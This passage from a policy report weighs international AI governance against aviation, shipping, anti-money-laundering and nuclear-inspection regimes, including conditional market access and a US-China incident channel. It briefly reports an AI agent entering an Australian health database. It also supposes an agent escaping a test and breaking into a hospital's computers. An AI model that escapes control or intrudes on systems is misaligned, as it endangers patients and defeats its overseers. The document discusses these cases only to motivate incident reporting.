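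The comparison with ARC-AGI-3 exaggerates the problem in one respect. A higher score does not by itself make a safety rule out of date, just as SOLAS does not need rewriting whenever a shipyard builds a larger ship. A duty to test models before release, protect their weights and report serious incidents would have made sense in 2023 and still does. The details go out of date quickly, such as which tests to run or, as with the EU's compute threshold, how much compute makes a model worth examining.

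Governments could put the lasting duties in a treaty and let a technical committee revise the details within weeks. Similarly, a national aviation regulator can already ground an aircraft model in a day, as many did with the 737 MAX, without waiting for ICAO to change a standard. Part of the container rule's 46 months was preparation time for ports and shippers, and an AI developer can usually adopt a new test faster than a port can install weighbridges.

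States would have to trust a fast committee a lot, though. They agree to tacit acceptance for lifeboats and fire doors because a bad rule would do them little harm. The United States is unlikely to let a committee that includes China decide at short notice which American models need more testing, and China would be just as unlikely to give a committee led by Americans that power over Chinese models. Each would probably want the right to opt out, as ICAO members can. If both opted out, the rule would not apply to most of the models it was written for.

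### Where governments stood in late 2026

AI has quickly become a major subject at the UN. It came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly's general debate in September, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That same week, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

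The UN's main forum for negotiation is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which 170 countries attended in Geneva in July. The next round is in May 2027. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, call for independent tests before release and incident reporting. They also say the scientists who study AI risks and the diplomats who negotiate about them have no structured way to talk to each other. At IMO, by contrast, technical sub-committees draft the rules that governments adopt.

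The United States opposes anything that resembles a world regulator. In February its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the country "totally" rejects global governance of AI (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He told the Security Council in September that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

China publicly takes the opposite position. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same meeting that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and called for a global framework soon, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also criticised exclusive groups that force countries to choose sides. China has set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Fu described as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. But China may still refuse foreign checks on its own best models. As the country trying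 to catch up, it gains from rules that keep technology open. The World Internet Conference report, which Chinese researchers largely wrote, blames export controls for reducing opportunities to cooperate.

The United States and China have nevertheless reached some limited agreements. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but they could not agree on what to call the subject. The American statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese statement refers to AI.

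Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he reported an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement as unaffected by the competition between the two countries, AsiaOne reports. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips. The agreement covers military decisions, which a civilian regime would leave out, but Bessent did not explain how either side could verify the other's compliance.

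Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, argued in 2025 that states were unwilling to create an AI agency as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention an agency, although the Secretary-General had earlier supported the idea. Outside the EU, governments were wary of new AI laws because they feared losing a competitive advantage. Chesterman added that AI is harder to define and contain than nuclear material, and that no AI disaster had shocked governments as Hiroshima and Nagasaki did.

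Chesterman is especially credible here because he argued for an international AI agency in 2021 and later worked for the UN's advisory body on AI. The United States has since rejected global governance even more firmly, which supports his main point. The incidents of 2026 slightly weaken his point about the lack of a shock, although none of them is known to have killed anyone.

### Starting without the rivals

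Supporters of an AI regime can reply that the aviation regime also began without some major powers. The Soviet Union withdrew from the Chicago conference shortly before it opened in 1944. The convention came into force in 1947 after 26 states had ratified it, and the Soviet Union did not join ICAO until 1970. The People's Republic of China began to take part in 1974. By then, airlines and regulators had decades of common practice that the newcomers could adopt.

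The United States and the Soviet Union made a reciprocal aviation deal that worked during the Cold War, even though the Soviet Union had not yet joined ICAO. In 1968, under an agreement between the two governments, the American airline Pan Am and the Soviet airline Aeroflot began flying between New York and Moscow, which gave each side a route.

Chesterman, drawing on a history by Waqar Zaidi, describes more ambitious plans from the 1930s and 1940s. British and American campaigners wanted to put aviation under international control, and some versions of their plans included an international air force to keep the peace. Those plans failed, while the modest rules for civil aviation survived. This suggests that a narrow technical agreement on AI has better prospects than an agency with sweeping powers.

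ICAO could function without the Soviet Union because most international flights did not involve it. An AI regime without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the developers of frontier models. Its members could still agree on tests and incident reports and use them at home, which would help if the two countries joined later but would do much less to reduce the danger in the meantime.

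Fear can speed up agreement. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, IMO's members agreed that November to write new security rules for ships and ports. They adopted the rules in December 2002 and had them in force by July 2004. The process took 32 months, compared with 46 for the container rule. The security rules targeted deliberate misuse, which is also one of the main dangers of AI. But governments acted after thousands of people had died, and nobody wants to wait for a comparable AI disaster.

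Rivals have also agreed on safety rules for military craft when both sides feared an accident. Soviet and American warships used to harass each other at close range, and several collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for keeping clear and signalling intentions. It did not limit the number of warships or let anyone inspect them, which helps explain why both navies could accept it.

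The US-Chinese incident channel is a similar idea. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft. At the Security Council, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, and Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

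A common definition would be the most useful next step for the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements leave out who would staff it and what would happen after an alert. Suppose an American developer's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. A quick warning could save lives there, but the United States would have to tell its main rival that the agent had escaped and perhaps how it had broken in. The two governments need to agree in advance on what they would disclose, because during an emergency each will have strong reasons to say as little as possible.

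## Auditing states and closing markets to those that fail

If a group of states started an AI regime without the United States and China, they would need a way to attract other countries and to check that members kept their promises. Trager and colleagues have the most developed plan for both. Their International AI Organization would audit governments, as ICAO and IMO do, and its members would close their markets to AI from countries that failed the audit. They call this kind of enforcement conditional market access.

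### From minimum standards to automatic bans

The plan starts with minimum standards, which the organisation would write together with national regulators. As one possible version, the paper suggests that every member should license:

- frontier models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, whose developers would describe the data, hardware and training method to the regulator beforehand;
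- companies that use more than a set amount of compute for training, which would have to show that their systems are secure;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips, which could not serve unlicensed companies.

The 200-billion-weight model in the earlier example used 24 times the first threshold. The paper expects the threshold to change as training methods improve.

National regulators would then apply the standards to companies. Trager and colleagues prefer this to international inspection partly because an international inspector who learns how a frontier model works could pass that knowledge to a rival country. A state too small to have its own AI regulator could ask the organisation to do the technical checks, but it would still impose any penalties itself.

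Before certifying a state, the organisation's auditors would check whether it had adopted the rules and could reliably enforce them. A state with an excellent AI law but too few officials to enforce it should fail.

Members would allow imports of AI products only if every country in the supply chain was certified. This rule would cover both software and ordinary goods that contain AI. Members could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries. The paper suggests copying the "no undercut" policy of existing export control groups, which stops a buyer turned down by one member from shopping around among the others.

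Under the plan, a state could be required to write these bans into its own law before it received a certificate. Normally, a government has to find the political will to punish a rule-breaker, and it may hope that another government will act first. Here the bans would apply by default, and a government that wanted to spare an ally would have to get the international rules changed. The paper acknowledges that this could make the regime brittle, because if one key market left, others might follow.

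Trager and colleagues argue that world trade law allows such bans for safety or national security, as long as they are not disguised protectionism. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that the regime could start with a few major players, who would agree on the first standards and use their trade policies to bring in others.

### What ICAO and IMO audits find

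ICAO has audited states since 1999. Its auditors work through several hundred questions about a country's aviation authority, such as whether it has enough qualified inspectors and whether it follows up on the problems those inspectors find. The auditors mark each answer satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the state's score is the percentage marked satisfactory. In its 2023 audit, Nigeria had 53 unsatisfactory answers on airports and scored 57.5 percent in that area, which implies about 125 questions on airports alone. Nigeria's overall score rose from 70 to 91 percent after a follow-up visit in 2026, according to Omobola in the newspaper Vanguard.

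ICAO publishes countries' audit scores in an online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*. ICAO (2025) reported a global average of 67.7 percent at the end of 2024, with 133 of the 187 audited states scoring at least 60 percent. The Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes* gives a more recent average of 69 percent. States scored lowest on resolving safety problems, averaging 57 percent. AI regulation could have the same weakness, because a government can pass a law much faster than it can build an agency that gets companies to fix problems.

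Scores can also fall. Among the audit results from 2022 to 2024, 25 rose by an average of 11 points and 17 fell by an average of 17 points. An AI certificate would therefore need an expiry date, or at least a quick way to withdraw it.

ICAO's most serious finding is a "significant safety concern", which means that a state's poor oversight poses an immediate risk, not that a particular airline is unsafe. At the end of 2024, nine concerns were open in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Zimbabwe has since resolved its concern, as ATCNews' *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (2026) reports. Russian airlines have kept flying to Turkey and China despite ICAO's finding.

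IMO discloses less about its audits than ICAO does. Under its revised audit rules, IMO (2025) shares each state's audit reports with all member governments but publishes them only if that state agrees. The state also has a say in who audits it. IMO's summaries of common failings do not name countries. The new rules do add a public chart of how well each state implements its obligations, which is a first step towards ICAO's openness.

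| | ICAO audit | IMO audit | US assessment of foreign states |
|---|---|---|---|
| What auditors examine | The state's oversight of aviation | The state's work as a flag, port and coastal state | The aviation authority behind foreign airlines |
| What the public learns | A score in each area | A chart; full reports with the state's consent | Category 1 (pass) or Category 2 (fail) |
| What follows a bad result | A plan to fix the problems; sometimes a published safety concern | A plan to fix the problems within three years | No new routes to the United States |

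Both UN agencies audit states slowly. ICAO carried out 15 safety audits in 2025, according to its *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025*. At that rate, auditing all 193 members would take almost 13 years, although ICAO chooses states by risk and makes shorter visits between audits. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports that states asked to postpone seven activities that year. In the same newsletter, a senior official in the audit programme says ICAO needs to explore time limits for old results. IMO has just finished its first round of mandatory audits, which began in 2016 and covered 168 states. The second starts in July 2027.

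An AI certificate from 2016 would be no use in judging how a country regulates today's models. But very few countries have frontier developers, so an AI organisation could audit those every six months and the rest much less often. Finding auditors would be harder. ICAO has a roster of 114 qualified auditors and experts, many of them on loan from governments. People who can judge whether a regulator understands a frontier model are scarcer, and AI companies pay them very well.

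It is uncertain whether the audits themselves make flying safer. ICAO took the lowest fatal accident rate from 1975 to 1999, applied it to the growing traffic since then, and showed that there were far fewer accidents than this rate projected. Trager and colleagues similarly note that accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous increase in passengers. But both comparisons also reflect better engines, navigation and pilot training, and ICAO acknowledges that several efforts contributed. A better test would compare accident rates in states whose audit scores rose with rates in similar states whose scores did not, though accidents are so rare that this would need many years of data.

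### The FAA's penalty for Mexico

An ICAO audit has no automatic effect on trade. The United States therefore runs its own programme, the International Aviation Safety Assessment. Before the US government gives a foreign airline a permit, it asks the FAA whether the home authority can properly certify and supervise the airline. The FAA uses ICAO's standards but makes its own judgment. In April 2025, the FAA's list, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), placed Bangladesh and a group of Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2.

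Mexico failed the FAA's safety assessment in May 2021. According to *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021), Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own flight numbers, which hurt partnerships such as the one between Delta and Aeromexico. FAA inspectors also watched Mexican flights more closely.

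The downgrade penalized airlines for their government's failings. That can be unfair to a well-run airline, but it gives a powerful industry a reason to demand a better regulator. The FAA sent experts to Mexico several times to help and restored the top rating in September 2023, almost 28 months after the downgrade (FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023)).

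The improvement may not have lasted. El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026) reported in October 2026 that a new assessment had produced 21 findings. Mexico keeps its top rating for now, and a final decision is due in February 2027. American auditors plan to return on 16 December to check what Mexico has fixed, according to El Financiero's *¿Adiós a la categoría 1?* (2026). According to that article's headline, officials admit the same failings have recurred for 15 years. The Mexican regulator has also sealed the American audits for five years on national security grounds (El Financiero's *¿Categoría 1 aérea en riesgo?* (2026)). A government that seals reports on its airline supervision would very likely want to seal reports on AI too.

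Thailand took far longer to recover. ICAO raised a significant safety concern there in 2015, the FAA downgraded the country the same year, and ICAO lifted its concern in October 2017 (Flight Safety Foundation's *ICAO Lifts Thailand’s Safety ‘Red Flag’* (2017)). The FAA did not restore the top rating until April 2025 (Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025)). One likely reason is that Thailand had less to lose. Thai Airways had ended its Los Angeles flights before the downgrade, whereas the United States is by far the most important foreign market for Mexican airlines.

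The threat of losing a market therefore works best when the market is large and the country being threatened is smaller and depends on it. Mexico could hardly threaten the United States the way the FAA can threaten Mexico. If the United States refused to join an International AI Organization, the organization's members would have to ban American AI and every product containing it. Most hospitals, banks and software companies in those countries would struggle to comply, and their governments would probably back down. The plan is much more credible against a small country that tries to become an AI haven.

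### A discharge letter and an uncertified model

Suppose a hospital in a member state buys a program from a domestic software company to draft discharge letters. The company sends each patient's notes to a routing firm in another certified country, which forwards them to the cheapest suitable model out of forty. On some nights that model runs on a server in an uncertified country.

| Who checks | What they can see | What they cannot see |
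|---|---|---|
| A customs officer | Nothing, because no goods cross the border | The whole transaction |
| A regulator monitoring internet traffic | Encrypted messages to the routing firm | Which model answered |
| A regulator inspecting the software company | Its contract with the routing firm and the bills | Which model answered, unless the bills say so |
| A regulator inspecting the routing firm | Logs of each request and payments to the developers | A model's true origin, if someone has renamed it |
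| An expert testing the program | Answers that resemble a known model's | Proof of where the model came from |

The fourth check is the only one that can reliably catch the violation, and it needs the cooperation of the routing firm's home state. Even that check may fail if the uncertified developer publishes its model's weights, because the routing firm can then run a copy in its own data centre, with no traffic or payment to the uncertified country. The firm might fine-tune the copy and rename it, or use its answers to train a smaller model. The import rule would have to specify whether that smaller model still counts as AI from an uncertified state.

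Ordinary goods raise the same problem. An engineer might use an uncertified model to write the control program for a hospital pump. A customs officer can weigh and X-ray the pump but can't tell from this who or what wrote the program.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products and that export control systems would probably have to adapt. They also mention techniques for marking who owns a digital file and showing that nobody has altered it. These techniques help an honest supplier prove where its model came from, but they do not reveal the origin of a file whose supplier has removed the marks.

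Fines could make up for some of the poor visibility. Suppose the program drafts 10 million letters a year, and the uncertified model costs 0.2 cents a letter instead of 2 cents. The software company saves $180,000 a year by using it. If regulators catch 5 percent of violators each year, the fine has to exceed $3.6 million to make cheating unprofitable. A large company would take that risk seriously, but a small one might go bankrupt and reopen under another name.

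However, the ban can put pressure on a government without catching everyone who breaks it. If respectable hospitals and banks stopped buying a country's AI, its developers might lose most of their foreign revenue even if some customers cheated, and they would lobby for certification as Mexico's airlines did. This is the best argument for the plan, and it applies well to developers that sell access to their models. It is weaker for developers that give their weights away, because they earn little or nothing from most foreign copies. The plan also offers no protection against criminals who use uncertified models.

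### The example of money laundering

One reply to these doubts is that governments already police money that crosses borders as data. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has no port inspectors and is not based on a treaty. Government experts assess each country against 40 recommendations and judge whether its system achieves 11 practical outcomes, such as convicting money launderers. The FATF then puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey" list and the worst cases on a "black" list.

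Banks do most of the enforcement. If a Pakistani textile exporter wants payment in dollars, its bank normally needs an account at a bank that can settle dollar payments in New York. The New York bank could lose its licence and face large fines if it handles criminal money. HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion in 2012 over such failings. When a country goes on the grey list, foreign banks may therefore ask customers from that country for more documents, charge them more or close their accounts.

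This pressure seems to change laws. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022 and passed a series of laws to get off it. The political scientist Julia Morse has found that listed countries were quicker than others to make financing terrorism a crime. Trager and colleagues cite the FATF's own figures that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. Listing cannot explain all of that rise, because countries also had other reasons to adopt the rules, including technical help and pressure from allies.

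There is much less evidence that the regime reduces crime. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to assess because launderers try to avoid notice. In 2011, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized well under 1 percent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That estimate predates most of the improvement in compliance, and seizures do not measure how many criminals were deterred. Still, if the regime had clearly worked, there would probably be better numbers after more than three decades.

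The FATF's example shows that market access can be made conditional without a physical asset such as a ship. Conditional access does require an intermediary that nearly everyone must use, and that has records and something to lose. For AI, cloud providers, app stores and routing firms could fill this role. They could be required to hold a licence, log which models they run, and refuse models from uncertified countries. For a frontier model that stays on its developer's servers, this could work about as well as bank supervision does.

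Banks have two advantages that AI intermediaries lack. First, a transfer between banks lowers one account and raises another, so investigators can compare two sets of records, whereas copying a model takes nothing from the original holder. Second, criminals who avoid banks have to handle cash, which is awkward in large amounts (a million dollars in hundred-dollar bills weighs about 10 kilograms) and can be spent only once. Someone who avoids cloud providers needs only a downloaded model and suitable hardware, and can use the model as often as they like.

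The FATF also shows the limits of pressure on powerful countries. Its 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies. One bad grade does not put a country on a list, but even if the United States were listed, it is hard to imagine the world's banks cutting off American banks.

### What research on treaties suggests

Trager and colleagues support their plan with *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), in which Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties. They found that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while those on human rights, the environment, security and maritime matters mostly did not. Of the design choices examined, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make treaties in these other fields more effective.

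This supports including enforcement in an AI agreement, but it doesn't show that trade penalties would make one work. Hoffman and colleagues grouped treaties by subject. A trade treaty may succeed because its members already wanted to trade, and an AI safety treaty would not gain that advantage just by using trade sanctions. Governments also choose which treaties to join and how strong to make them, so the members of an agreement with tough enforcement may already have been unusually committed. The maritime result is a reason not to assume that shipping treaties are a proven model.

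### Supervised self-regulation and nuclear inspections

Two regimes from outside transport could supply conditions that AI lacks. The first is American financial regulation, which offers a way to get expert rules quickly. Brokerage firms that deal with the public must generally join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. Members fund FINRA, so it can hire specialists without relying on government budgets.

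An AI version of FINRA could update its tests every few months and pay enough to attract people who understand frontier models. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can easily control it. There are about five frontier developers, so each would have great influence over the rules for itself and its rivals. The government supervisor would need enough experts of its own to notice when a rule was too convenient for the developers.

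The limits of its authority would matter too. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage but did not discover his fraud, which he ran through an advisory business that FINRA said was outside its jurisdiction. An AI body that examined only products on sale could miss a dangerous model that a developer used internally. FINRA's power also extends only as far as American law, so an AI body like it would improve national regulation without solving the problem of foreign developers.

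Nuclear safeguards address a different weakness, the need to trust a government's account of what happens on its own territory. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit nuclear sites, measure the material there and compare it with what the state has declared. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so they know how large a discrepancy matters. Under the International AI Organization, only the home regulator would inspect a frontier developer. If the United States or China protected its companies from scrutiny, the organisation's auditors might see a well-written law and never learn that officials weren't enforcing it.

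Inspectors could count the AI chips in a data centre in much the same way, and perhaps check which large training runs had used them. They could not keep track of model weights, which are too easy to copy.

Even with plutonium, inspectors can only check the sites they know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had hidden nuclear sites from the IAEA. The agency then began to use intelligence from member states, and it restricted who could see that intelligence so that governments would be willing to share it. Trager and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI, though they expect leading states to withhold some of what they know.

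They also point out that IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers that accepted the treaty, including the United States and China, did not have to open their weapons programmes to inspection. An AI agreement on the same terms would require inspections of data centres in countries such as Portugal but not in the United States or China, where most frontier models are made.
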